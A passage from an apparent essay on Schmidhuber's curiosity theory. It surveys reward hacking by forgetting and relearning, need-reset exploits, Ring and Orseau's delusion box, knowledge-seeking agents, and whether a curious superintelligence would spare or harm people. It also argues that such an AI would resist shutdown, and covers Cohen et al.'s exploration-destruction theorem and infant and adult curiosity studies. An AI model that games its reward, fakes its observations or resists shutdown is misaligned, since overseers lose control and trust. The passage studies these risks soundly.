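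The other gap is that the 2008 design misses damage between rounds of learning, because the compressor tests the predictor only before and after each round. The next round starts with the damaged predictor and counts the repair as progress, so the agent earns 500 bits for the repair without losing any for the damage. A designer could prevent this by keeping a protected copy of the last predictor and using it as the baseline for the next round.

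Schmidhuber's controller has no action that edits the predictor directly. However, neural networks often lose old patterns when they train on new data, so a controller could make the predictor forget by choosing what to observe. It could learn to do this by finding that a certain routine brings reward, without understanding why.

### Agents with a reset button

A cap on the total reward does not guarantee that a learning agent will ignore a useless source of reward. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this with a reward for satisfying needs. The agent had needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time. The reward at each step was the fall in the sum of the squared needs. That sum started at 0.75, so, as with signed progress on fixed data, the total reward was capped, and no agent could earn more than 0.75 in an episode.

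The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world, for an additional reward of up to 1. It learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs when it had no way to cheat, but in only 2 of 80 when Metoyer added an action that reset all needs to zero. In a second task, the number of successful runs fell from 20 of 20 to none.

The agents earned less reward than they could have. In the settings with the reset action, Metoyer found a solution for each of 200 sampled layouts, and every solution earned at least 1.46 in total, about twice what any failing agent could get. The best of these solutions used the reset once or twice. The trained agents never learned these solutions, and their choices stayed close to random. When 0.1 was subtracted from the reward for each reset, the agents again solved the task in every run.

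Some agents without the reset action found another loop. They kept dropping the key and picking it up again, which relieved one need while the other two grew. Nine such agents had an average total reward of −0.94. A signed rule can make a loop's total reward negative, but an agent whose learning method responds to frequent small rewards may still repeat it.

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) then ran an automated search for better rewards of the same type, using 1,560 training runs. The search selected a reward that helped agents learn, but the search never included a reset action. When Metoyer added one, the average success rate during training fell from 83% to 14%, below that of agents without any intrinsic reward.

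Neither experiment used compression progress. The reset was a much easier trick than forgetting would be, because needs grow back by themselves, while a predictor has to lose knowledge before it can regain it. The results still weaken the argument that a trick is harmless because it does not increase reward in the long run.

### The delusion box

An agent that controls its inputs does not need to alter its predictor to earn reward without learning about the world. In the 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Mark Ring of IDSIA, Schmidhuber's laboratory, and Laurent Orseau of AgroParisTech studied this case with an imaginary device they call the delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent sends it a program, which the box uses to turn the true observation into the one the agent receives. At first the box passes every observation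 on unchanged.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan in the same way as AIXI but have different utilities.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The reward signal in its observations | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Early observation of a reached goal | Displays the evidence of success |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of correct predictions | Produces a predictable sequence |
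| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible worlds it can rule out, by weight | Mostly leaves the box alone |

The reinforcement learning agent can start using the box before it is certain that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box and the maximum is 1, it will start by the time it thinks the box is more than two-thirds likely to exist. Ring and Orseau add that a Gödel machine would not prevent this.

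The goal-seeking agent will try the box at an even lower probability of success, because its utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose reaching the goal takes 20 steps, while the box can display the evidence in five. The false success is then worth 2¹⁵ times as much as the real one, so the agent will try the box even if it thinks the chance of it working is only one in 30,000.

The prediction-seeking agent has to replace what it sees, because seeing any part of a complicated world could cause a prediction error, so it no longer observes the world at all. The reinforcement learning agent can falsify only its reward and continue to observe the world.

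The box is useless to the knowledge-seeking agent because the agent wrote the program and can work out the result. The box would give the same output in every possible world that contains it, so seeing that output rules none of those worlds out. The agent learns more from the world outside the box.

Ring and Orseau call these results statements and arguments rather than theorems and proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that plans with full knowledge of the world, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

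They also considered a world that can rewrite the agent's code. Under simplifying conditions, the reinforcement learning agent then acts exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code, because the box gives it maximum reward as long as the code survives. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect itself, but it doesn't learn anything just by surviving.

### Knowledge-seeking agents

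In Ring and Orseau's version, the utility of a history h is

u(h) = −ρ(h)

where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of all the worlds that fit the history. Suppose there are eight equally likely worlds without any randomness. At the start they all fit, so the utility is −1. If the agent makes an observation that only two of them predict, the utility rises to −0.25.

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, developed this agent further and proved that, for certain ways of weighting the future, its behaviour becomes optimal by its own standard in the long run. A close relative, which *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) calls the Shannon version, uses the logarithm of the probability instead. If e stands for a possible sequence of future observations and ξ for the agent's mixture of candidate worlds, this version maximises

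V_H = Σ_e ξ(e) × log₂(1/ξ(e))

This is the expected Shannon surprise, so it has the usual problem with noise. In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau concedes that his 2011 agent may "stare at a detuned TV screen forever", and that one could call this self-delusion.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, removed the problem by rewarding information gain. With candidate worlds μ₁, μ₂ and so on, and weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the new agent maximises

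V_I = Σ_i w_i Σ_e μ_i(e) × log₂( μ_i(e) / ξ(e) )

The fraction compares what one candidate predicts with what the whole mixture predicts. If all candidates agree that a coin is fair, the fraction is always 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the agent earns no reward for tossing it, whereas the older formula gives one bit per toss. For the first red box, V_H is one bit and V_I is 0.53 bits. The remaining 0.47 bits come from chance and would be left even if the agent knew which candidate was true. In worlds without randomness this remainder is zero, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* confirms that the two formulas then agree.

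Orseau and colleagues showed that the 2013 agent does not treat noise as information and avoids traps it could never escape. They also proved that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, a guarantee that AIXI lacks. Orseau explains in the interview that a knowledge-seeking agent doesn't have to divide its time between exploring and using what it knows, because exploring is its whole purpose.

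Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give an example in which the older agent earns utility without learning anything because its probabilities don't add up to one. There are two equally likely worlds, and either may end before the next observation. Action α leads to a 0 in one world and a 1 in the other, each with a probability of only 0.1. Action β leads to a 0 in both worlds, with a probability of 0.5, so the agent can tell the worlds apart only by choosing α. But it values α at 0.43 and β at 0.5, so it chooses β. If it rescales its probabilities to add up to one, it values α at one bit and β at zero.

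Like AIXI, these agents are ideals. Leike and Hutter proved that a program can approximate a nearly optimal knowledge-seeking agent by repeatedly revising its choice until it settles, but the program cannot detect when it has settled. They also describe how the BayesExp agent uses the 2013 formula. It explores whenever the information it could gain exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time, and otherwise pursues external reward. This guarantees optimal behaviour only on average over time. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) proves a stronger guarantee, that the value of the agent's behaviour itself approaches the optimum, provided that the agent plans only a limited distance ahead.

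### What Schmidhuber's agent would do with the box

If Schmidhuber's agent pursued external reward, it would have the same reason as any reinforcement learner to set that reward to the maximum. A purely curious agent cannot do this, because its reward comes from tests of its own predictor. It would also stop earning reward from a constant picture, as it does in the dark room, so it has little in common with the prediction-seeking agent.

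Schmidhuber's agent most resembles the knowledge-seeking agent, but it can still earn reward from the box. Orseau argues in the interview that an agent cannot introduce new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would introduce. This is true of an ideal reasoner, which draws every conclusion at once. But in Schmidhuber's agent, a controller writes the program for the box, and a separate, limited predictor has to learn the output.

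Suppose a 300-bit program draws an intricate pattern that fills a million bits. The predictor cannot run programs, so it first stores the whole pattern. After some training, it needs only 10,000 bits, and the agent earns 990,000. The controller then sends another program. A knowledge-seeking agent would gain nothing, because it could run the 300-bit program itself and predict every bit. The box could also use noise from the outside world as a secret key and reveal it later, which would make the encryption trick possible again without building a device.

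Schmidhuber might not call this cheating. In the 2008 abstract, he defines curiosity as the desire "to create or discover" regular data. A mathematician who studies structures she invented learns something real, although not about her surroundings. The formula rewards both kinds of learning in the same way, so an agent with a delusion box would study its own inventions instead of the world whenever that would save more bits over its lifetime.

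The two agents also differ in how much reward they can earn. The mixture ξ contains every candidate world with its weight, so the fraction μ_i(e)/ξ(e) can never exceed 1/w_i. If the true world has a shortest description of 10,000 bits and a weight of 2^−10,000, the agent can gain at most 10,000 bits of information about it over its lifetime. Compression progress has no such limit, because the same short law can save bits on any amount of data. The limit also prevents the knowledge-seeking agent from earning unlimited reward from an endless supply of random keys, which it treats as noise once it has recognised that the world picks them by chance.

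The drawback of this protection is that the knowledge-seeking agent gets no reward for finding a law in old data. Schmidhuber's theory does reward such discoveries, which real agents need, but this is also why his agent can fool itself.

Rewarding information gain does not guarantee learning in every environment either. Metoyer cites an environment that Viteri and colleagues constructed, in which agents that maximise information gain, or one of several other exploration rewards, acquire information less well than they could.

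### Defining utility over a model of the world

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed in 2012 that an agent's utility should depend on its model of the world instead of its observations. The agent first learns a model from its history, then calculates utility from the state of the world that the model describes.

The robot that needs petrol could satisfy a utility based on observations by having the box display a full reading on the fuel gauge. A utility based on a model would instead reward petrol in the tank. A plan to falsify the gauge would then score badly, because the robot's model predicts a false reading and an empty tank.

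The proposal requires an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. That is a fair answer for ordinary errors, but it doesn't cover an agent whose observations have been false since its first step. Such an agent would learn a good model of the illusion and pursue its goals there.

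The designer also has to find the petrol in a model that the agent learned by itself. This will be harder if, as Hibbard (2015) expects in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, future systems learn models too complex for people to understand. He therefore wants the agent to learn human values statistically. An agent could then raise its utility by changing what people value, so he proposes having people at one point in time judge the outcomes at another.

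Curiosity fits this scheme poorly. Its reward depends on the quality of the model, so an agent that forgets and relearns is changing the same model that is supposed to stop it from cheating. A designer could try to count only the bits saved on data that the model attributes to the outside world. This would exclude patterns from the delusion box, but also mathematics. The boundary between the outside world and what the agent makes itself would be hard to draw even in the case of a child who learns about gravity from a block tower she built.

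## Whether a curious AI would be safe for people

An agent that studies the outside world will sooner or later study people, and Schmidhuber expects this to go well for them. In a 2017 interview with The Hindu, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, he predicts machines smarter than people within a few decades and says they will be "super interested in us" as long as they do not understand life and civilisation. Elon Musk made a similar argument in 2023, when he proposed that his new company, xAI, make its AI safe by making it "maximally curious".

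### What Schmidhuber expects

Schmidhuber expects this interest to fade. In another interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he says AIs will at first want to understand life completely, including their own origins in human civilisation, but will lose interest once they do. He expects other AIs to then become their best source of information, and sees "some sort of protection through lack of interest" in this. He also expects AIs to leave Earth, because the rest of the solar system receives about two billion times as much solar energy. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he compares people to ants, which humans don't kill just for being less clever.

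Metacast's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), a summary of a later interview, attributes to him the stronger claim that superintelligent AI scientists will be motivated to protect life. This is the summary's wording, and in the other interviews he says only that AIs will be interested in humans at first and then become indifferent.

He has been much less hopeful about making all such machines friendly. In an email interview from around 2011, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he quotes one of his own papers, which calls attempts to ensure that all AIs will be provably friendly "doomed". He argues that once somebody publishes a workable self-improving AI that accepts any goal, many users will give it different goals, some of which will conflict with those of humans. He expects competition for physical resources to determine which goals spread, and the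 survivors to define in hindsight which values were good. One reader agreed with the prediction but was shocked that Schmidhuber had not drawn the obvious conclusion that nobody should publish such an AI.

In the same interview, he was asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe people out, and he answered "Low for the next few months". He has been more optimistic elsewhere. He told Deutsche Telekom that he was "not worried at all", and he told Tian (2024), in *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, that AI currently poses no new existential threat and that people should fear hydrogen bombs much more. He recommends raising AIs like children, in a friendly, rational and responsible way, but admits that this guarantees nothing, especially when the child is smarter than its parents.

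He also has two arguments that do not depend on curiosity. According to Chartable's *Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber*, a podcast summary, he expects commercial incentives to favour beneficial AI. In StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026), he argues that robots that can solve a task only together will learn to help each other, so altruism follows from egoism. But companies have to please people only while people are their customers, and an egoistic AI has no reason to help people it does not need. In the StationLM interview, he also predicts that people who decline to merge with machines will become irrelevant and that far more capable minds will ignore them. Such people would have little to offer in return for help.

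The argument about competition is also hard to reconcile with Schmidhuber's optimism. If the AIs that gather the most resources win, an AI that uses resources to preserve people is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't.

### Musk's argument

The writer Scott Alexander quotes and criticises Musk's plan in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Musk said that an AI trying to understand the universe would be "pro-humanity", because humanity is "much more interesting than not", just as Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI taught a set of values might flip to the opposite set.

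xAI has since described its mission as advancing "our collective understanding of the universe". This is a goal for a company, and an AI model could serve it without being curious itself.

The argument that curiosity protects people has three steps:

1. A curious agent values whatever it can still learn from.
2. People offer it more to learn than a world without people would.
3. A curious agent will therefore keep people alive and well.

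Musk needs the AI's interest in people to last. Schmidhuber expects it to end and relies on the AIs going elsewhere.

### How long the interest lasts

In Schmidhuber's theory, a curious AI is by definition interested in whatever still brings it compression progress, but it could leave a subject before that progress ends. Suppose an AI gains a million bits of compression progress from studying people in the first year and half as much in each following year, while another subject would bring a steady 100,000 bits a year. In the fifth year people would bring only 62,500 bits, so the AI would change subjects after the fourth, when it could still gain a total of 125,000 bits from people.

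Schmidhuber's agent does not discount the future, so a small permanent gain can eventually outweigh this remainder. If taking over the land and energy that people use raised the yield of the other subject by 1%, or 1,000 bits a year, the total gain would exceed the remainder after 125 years.

A curious AI might have good reasons to keep a source of information about people, though that source may not have to be a free and happy human society. People keep producing new science, music and politics, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that living things may offer new regularities at every level of detail. The AI's yearly gain from studying people might therefore never fall below its gain from other subjects. Extinction is also permanent, so an AI that was unsure whether it had missed something would have a reason to keep people around.

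Alexander gives the example of scientists who set up colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown.

### Studying people without looking after them

The third step is the weakest. Alexander remarks that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, "but this rarely ends well for the ...". An AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals because they were inconvenient, and learn the rest from simulations. Eventually it would take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

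The formula for compression progress doesn't rule this out. Pain and happiness affect the reward only through the bits the agent saves by learning to compress data about them. Since the agent can also earn reward from old data, a sufficiently detailed scan of people would keep yielding reward after they were gone.

In The Hindu, Schmidhuber describes a good upbringing as one in which parents let children play and explore, but punish them for burning ants with a lens. Curiosity leads the child to burn the ants, and something other than curiosity has to stop the child. In his formula, the punishment is negative external reward, which protects the ants only if it outweighs what the child expects to learn.

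### Whether people are interesting enough

The comparison with Mars shows at most that people are more interesting than bare rock. A powerful AI would also compare people with everything else it could make from the same matter. Alexander asks whether people are more interesting than intelligent lizard-people, and whether they would remain so after a thousand years of study. An AI might also find the wrong things about people interesting. If fingerprint growth turned out to be the most complex thing about humans and food culture the most boring, the AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone nutrient sludge.

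Some of his examples assume definitions of curiosity other than Schmidhuber's. An AI that valued complexity might replace people with random noise. One that wanted to know the position of every atom might empty the solar system so that no atoms with unknown positions remained. Schmidhuber's agent would soon find both results boring, because it could learn nothing more from them.

Alexander also has a more general suspicion, which is harder to answer. He suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a "superstimulus", something that scores extremely high but that people would find very boring. The encryption device that Yudkowsky raised in 2009 is a superstimulus for compression progress, and it works just as well without people.

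### Installing the goal and taking it back

Alexander also doubts that anyone could give an AI this goal. Developers can reward behaviour that looks curious, such as uncovering Mayan cities or sending probes to the moons of Neptune, but many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training. An AI might explore only because knowledge helps it achieve some other goal, and it would then lose interest in people once studying them no longer served that goal.

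Alexander grants that this difficulty affects every developer, but he thinks curiosity makes it worse. An AI that follows orders is useful for office work now, so its developers can find and correct faults before it becomes very powerful. Its owner can also change his mind. Musk could order an obedient AI to try being curious, and order it to stop if it began dissecting people, but an AI whose only goal was curiosity would have no reason to obey.

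In Schmidhuber's theory, a curious AI would have a reason to resist being shut down. As long as it expects to keep learning, it would get more reward by running longer, as would the robot that looks for petrol.

Alexander has some sympathy for the plan. He values curiosity, and he agrees that programming one group's morality into an AI is disturbing, partly because it could end moral progress. He would accept understanding the universe as one of an AI's goals, but not as the whole safety strategy. He finds little evidence that trained values flip into their opposites, as Musk fears. OpenAI trained ChatGPT very hard to reject Nazism, and he has never seen it flip to supporting Nazism. If values did flip that easily, a curious AI's values could flip too, and it could come to prefer moon dust to cities.

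### Relying on indifference

If the AIs lose interest in people, people are safe only if Schmidhuber is right that indifferent machines will leave them alone. He supports this claim by pointing out that there are still lots of frogs, although people are much smarter than frogs. In the same answer, he concedes that humans have exterminated many species by accident, including some they never knew about. A species can also survive while many of its members are killed, as ants do when people destroy anthills to build houses.

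The abundance of resources in space is a better argument. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's energy, so even a very slight preference for the survival of people would be enough for AIs to leave it alone. But an indifferent AI has no such preference, and would take the Earth's share too if this were worth the effort. AIs will also need factories, energy and raw materials on Earth before they can build anything in space, and people need the same things. Schmidhuber says one should fear those who share one's goals and have to fight over them. By that rule, people would be in the most danger early on, before most AIs have left.

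### Agents that must try everything

A curious agent can also do harm by accident while finding out what its actions do. Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help, although exploration slowed the collection of external reward in one of the environments Storck tested in 1994. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter studied a more serious danger in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They asked what happens to an agent that explores enough to guarantee that it eventually acts optimally.

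They call an agent with policy π strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment ν,

V*_ν(h) − V^π_ν(h) → 0 with probability 1

as the history h grows. V^π is the discounted reward the agent can expect from now on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and V* is the most that any policy could expect from the same point. A weaker version requires only the average of this gap over time to approach zero. If one button pays out two-thirds of the time and another one-third, the strong version requires the probability of pressing the better button to approach 1. Under the weak version the agent may still deliberately press the worse button now and then, provided that it does so more and more rarely.

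Both versions are weak requirements, because the comparison always starts from the agent's present situation. An agent that has fallen into a trap still counts as optimal if it does as well as possible from there.

An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable world has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has pulled a lever 50 times without benefit and never pulls it again. Some computable world is exactly like the real one, except that the 51st pull brings maximum reward forever. The agent's observations fit both worlds equally well, so it would also stop pulling the lever in the second world, and would always fall short of the best possible value there. To be asymptotically optimal in both worlds, it has to pull the lever a 51st time, and then the same argument applies to the 52nd.

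The proof covers every computable course of action, for any finite number of steps, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. It assumes that no policy in the real world can bring the agent's value ever closer to the maximum. One of its three authors remembers wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out.

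### Destruction or incapacity

Cohen and colleagues derive their main theorem from this. For any event that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent might cause, with probability 1 either the event happens or the agent eventually stops getting recognisable chances to cause it. If each attempt succeeds with probability at least ε, the chance that the event has not happened after n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this bound is 37% after 1,000 attempts and about 0.005% after 10,000.

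When the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could lose this ability only by losing much of its power to act. They note that staff at mental hospitals know even a pen gives a patient the capacity for self-destruction. They prove a similar result for the weaker kind of optimality, but it requires that chances for the event recur with a frequency that doesn't shrink to zero.

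The theorem applies to any event definable from the agent's history, including disasters for people. An agent with this guarantee would eventually cause any disaster it kept getting a recognisable chance to cause. People could prevent this by taking away the chance. The theorem sets no time limit, so the disaster could also be too far in the future to matter.

Much of reinforcement learning avoids the issue by assuming that an agent can recover from every mistake. AIXI avoids it because it isn't guaranteed to learn to act optimally. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to that step never coming and 0.25 to the second action giving a reward of 1 from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, one early test of the second action raises the agent's expected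 value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed test at step 100, the probability that the second action will ever give a reward is less than 1%. Another test would lower the expected value to less than 0.46, so the agent stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behaviour in a dangerous world.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. It normally takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its beliefs, but sometimes lets a mentor, such as a human, choose instead. It defers more often when it expects to gain more information from the mentor's actions. The information it can gain over its lifetime is finite, so the probability that it defers approaches zero. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor if its discounting keeps its planning horizon bounded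 and the mentor's policy is among the candidates it considers.

Mentee was tested in a 10-by-10 grid where each square had a one-in-five chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee let the mentor choose its move in about 7% of steps.

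The guarantee covers only exploration, which the mentor makes safe. Mentee can still end up in a disaster while following its own plan if it generalises badly from what it has seen. It may also never discover anything the mentor would not try. Schmidhuber would probably object to this, since he argues in a talk, *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, 2024), that AIs without the freedom to set their own goals will not become as smart as those that have it.

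Cohen and colleagues also draw a comparison with children, whose parents try for years to keep their surroundings nearly safe to explore, accepting the risk of a broken arm but not of a broken neck. This makes Schmidhuber's advice about upbringing more precise. But the advice works only if the parent knows how to avoid the dangers, and no human has experience with the expansion into space that he predicts.

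### Agents paid for learning progress

The theorems about destruction do not apply directly to Schmidhuber's agent because it has a finite life, does not discount future rewards, and has no guarantee of asymptotic optimality. Using AIXI as its controller wouldn't provide that guarantee, since AIXI may stop exploring. The agent also has no reason to pull a lever for the 51st time if it expects to learn nothing from the result.

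A curious agent has a reason to protect itself, because death ends learning. If it recognises a cliff as dangerous, it will keep away from the edge, much as the knowledge-seeking agent of 2013 avoids traps. But Schmidhuber's agent has a more limited predictor and might not recognise the danger before it falls.

This caution does not extend to people's safety. A catastrophe that killed everyone but left the agent's sensors, memory and power supply intact would not be a trap for the agent, because it could go on learning. A reward for learning progress would make the agent avoid such a catastrophe only if it expected to learn more from living people than from the catastrophe and its aftermath.

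Mentee's guarantee does not apply to a curious agent either, because it concerns ordinary reward and holds only if the mentor does the exploring. A designer could borrow the idea by letting a mentor choose the experiments while a predictor learned from the results. But then the reward for learning would no longer determine where the agent explores, which was Schmidhuber's reason for introducing it.

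## Whether human curiosity, art and humour work this way

Schmidhuber also applies his theory to people. He claims that people find data interesting as long as they are learning to compress it better, and boring when they have nothing left to learn from it. On this view, interest depends on how fast their compression improves, not on the beauty, difficulty or newness of the data.

Schmidhuber sees his theory as a precise version of an idea from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who described how children fit new experiences into the mental schemas they already have (assimilation) and change the schemas when the experiences don't fit (accommodation). Schmidhuber interprets assimilation as compression and accommodation as an improvement in compression.

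### Falling apples, songs and jokes

Schmidhuber's main example from science is the falling apple. Suppose a physicist films a thousand falling apples and records the height of each one 50 times, at ten bits per reading. The record takes 500,000 bits. Newton's law implies that all the apples speed up at the same constant rate, so the physicist needs to store only a starting height for each apple and perhaps one bit per reading for measurement errors, or 60,000 bits. Filming more apples would not improve the compression further, so the physicist has to design new experiments. Schmidhuber thinks artists do much the same, except that scientists state exactly what the new regularity is. Someone looking at a painting may feel the progress without knowing which memories have become simpler.

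Schmidhuber contrasts pop songs with Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone works, whose harmonies are more complicated. He suggests that fewer people like Schönberg because many listeners can't pick up the structure, and he notes that those who have studied twelve-tone music tend to like it more. This fits the theory, but people who already like such music may be more likely to study it.

Schmidhuber says a joke is fun because the listener discovers a connection they hadn't noticed, and he compares laughter to the pleasure of learning a skill. When he learned to juggle as an adult, he kept the balls in the air for one second, then two, then four, and he saw an "idiotic grin" in the mirror whenever he improved. His small daughter grinned the same way when she first stood up.

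The theory leaves open why people laugh at jokes but seldom at laws of physics, which save far more bits. Speed may be part of the answer, because a punchline takes a second to understand and a physical law may take weeks, but people rarely laugh at the solution to a crossword clue, which can come just as suddenly. Compression progress may contribute to humour, but it doesn't distinguish humour from other kinds of insight.

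### What an experiment has to separate

Simpler explanations fit many of the same examples. People might prefer things that are new, that are moderately difficult, or that they predict badly. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a game in which the player guesses which of two outcomes will occur.

| Will the game be interesting? | Learning progress | Middling difficulty | Prediction error | Novelty |
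|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar coin, half the guesses wrong | No | No | Yes | No |
| Familiar game, always a quarter wrong | No | Yes | Somewhat | No |
| Familiar game, guesses now improving | Yes | Yes | Less and less | No |
| New game with random outcomes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

### Infants who look away

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 42 infants aged seven and eight months a series of boxes on a screen. Each box opened repeatedly to reveal a toy or nothing. The probability of a toy was fixed for each box but ranged from 0 to 1 across boxes. A statistical model estimated the Shannon surprise of each event from the events the infant had already seen. Infants were most likely to look away when the surprise was very low or very high, and least likely at about 1.25 bits, the surprise of an event with a probability of 42%.

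Squared surprise is large for events far from the average. Increasing it by one standard deviation raised the chance of looking away by only 5%. In a second experiment, with 30 infants and three boxes per scene, the same change raised that chance by 31%, or by 43% when the model also included which toy had appeared just before.

These results count against prediction error as the driver of curiosity, because the infants turned away from the most surprising events. The analysis also controlled for how long they had been watching, so fading novelty alone doesn't explain the curve. But the results don't show whether infants prefer learning progress or moderate difficulty. A toy that appears at random half the time keeps conveying about one bit per opening, close to the preferred level, even after the infant has nothing left to learn about it.

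A fixed best level of surprise also resembles the ideal ratios that Schmidhuber rejects. In *A Formal Theory of Creativity to Model the Creation of Art* (2012), for example, he cites the philosopher Max Bense, who argued in 1969 for a proportion of about 37% in aesthetic objects. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* supports Schmidhuber in rejecting an ideal that lies in the object itself. But simple patterns become less surprising with experience, so the paper doesn't rule out a fixed best level of surprise for the observer.

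Infants' looking times follow information gain more closely than surprise, as de Boer, Poli and colleagues found in *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (2025). Eight-month-olds watched a shape vanish from the centre of a screen and reappear in one of four places. One place was more likely than the others, with the shape appearing there 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. Suppose an infant initially gives each place a probability of 25%, and one appearance raises that place's probability to 40% and lowers the others to 20% each. The appearance has a surprise of two bits, but its information gain is only about 0.08 bits.

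The infants looked longer when the information gain was greater, but surprise had no significant effect. The analysis also controlled for the predictability of the sequence and the number of trials, so it separates learning from prediction error quite well, and at least partly from moderate difficulty and novelty. However, many of the infants came from a 2020 experiment with the same main result, so the two studies are not independent.

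De Boer and colleagues also tested the children's intelligence at age three and a half. Their preregistered linear analysis showed no relation between sensitivity to information gain and IQ. A more flexible curve explained 22% of the variation in IQ, but the relation held only among the 20 most sensitive children. This is weak evidence that curiosity in infancy helps later thinking.

### Where television viewers look

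Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, tested the idea on adults' eye movements. They used a program with simple simulated visual neurons to calculate how much each part of a video changed the program's beliefs. In one analysis, 72% of viewers' gaze shifts went to places with more of this "Bayesian surprise" than average, and the figure rose to 84% for places that all the viewers chose. According to *Human visual exploration reduces uncertainty about the sensed world*, Itti and Baldi found that Shannon information also attracts the eye, but less strongly.

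Schmidhuber counts this as support for the 1995 version of his theory, which used the same measure. The experiment helps separate changes in belief from unpredictability, but not from novelty, because a sudden movement is both new and informative. Someone watching for danger would look at it too. The experiment also didn't test difficulty. Shifts of gaze happen within moments, while Schmidhuber's examples involve learning over minutes or years.

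### Choosing what to learn

A stronger test lets people decide what to practise. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) gave 382 people four families of cartoon monsters and asked them to guess which of two foods each monster liked. Three families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth chose at random. After 15 practice guesses with each family, participants made 250 more, choosing the family each time. The researchers told about half of them to learn as much as possible for a test and let the others choose as they liked.

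The researchers modelled the appeal of each family as

U = w_PC × PC + w_LP × LP

Here PC is the number of correct answers in the last 15 guesses, LP is the change between the earlier and later parts of those guesses, and the two weights are specific to each person. Two families might both have a success rate of 60%, with one rising from 40% to 80% while the other stayed flat. The formula can therefore separate progress from difficulty and the error rate. A model with both terms fit best for 71% of the people preparing for the test and 74% of the others. Both terms still mattered when the model included familiarity, so novelty doesn't explain the result either.

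About 64% of the people who chose mainly by progress mastered all three rules, compared with 35% of those who chose mainly by difficulty.

But the experiment doesn't show that people generally seek progress. On a normalised scale from −1 to 1, the average weight for progress was only 0.08 in the free group and 0.06 in the other group, with standard deviations above 0.6. Many participants must have had negative weights, which means they tended to avoid the families on which they were improving. The free group made 33% of its choices from the easiest family and 23% from the random one, although Schmidhuber's agent would soon have stopped choosing either. All participants received one dollar regardless of performance, so some may have wanted to finish with little effort.

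An earlier study, by Adrien Baranes and colleagues in 2014, found no effect of progress. Adults chose among 64 games and reported how much they had improved, but their answers didn't predict which games they chose next. Participants moved from easier to harder games and preferred new ones.

Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, suspected that people report their own learning progress badly, so they calculated it with a model. Fifty-five students guessed where three cartoon characters would reappear from behind a hedge, and could switch characters at any time. When a student's progress was one standard deviation higher, the odds of switching fell by about 12%, while novelty had no significant effect. When students chose the next character, novelty mattered more (odds ratio 2.39) than expected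 progress (1.27).

This experiment separates progress from novelty, but less clearly from low prediction error. The model measured current progress as the previous error minus the latest one, so a bad guess followed by a lucky one counted as progress. Students may have stayed with a character partly because they had just guessed well. Oudeyer and his colleagues had raised a similar objection to Schmidhuber's 1991 method. The analysis also did not include moderate difficulty as a rival explanation, although the students most often named the character with intermediate noise as their favourite.

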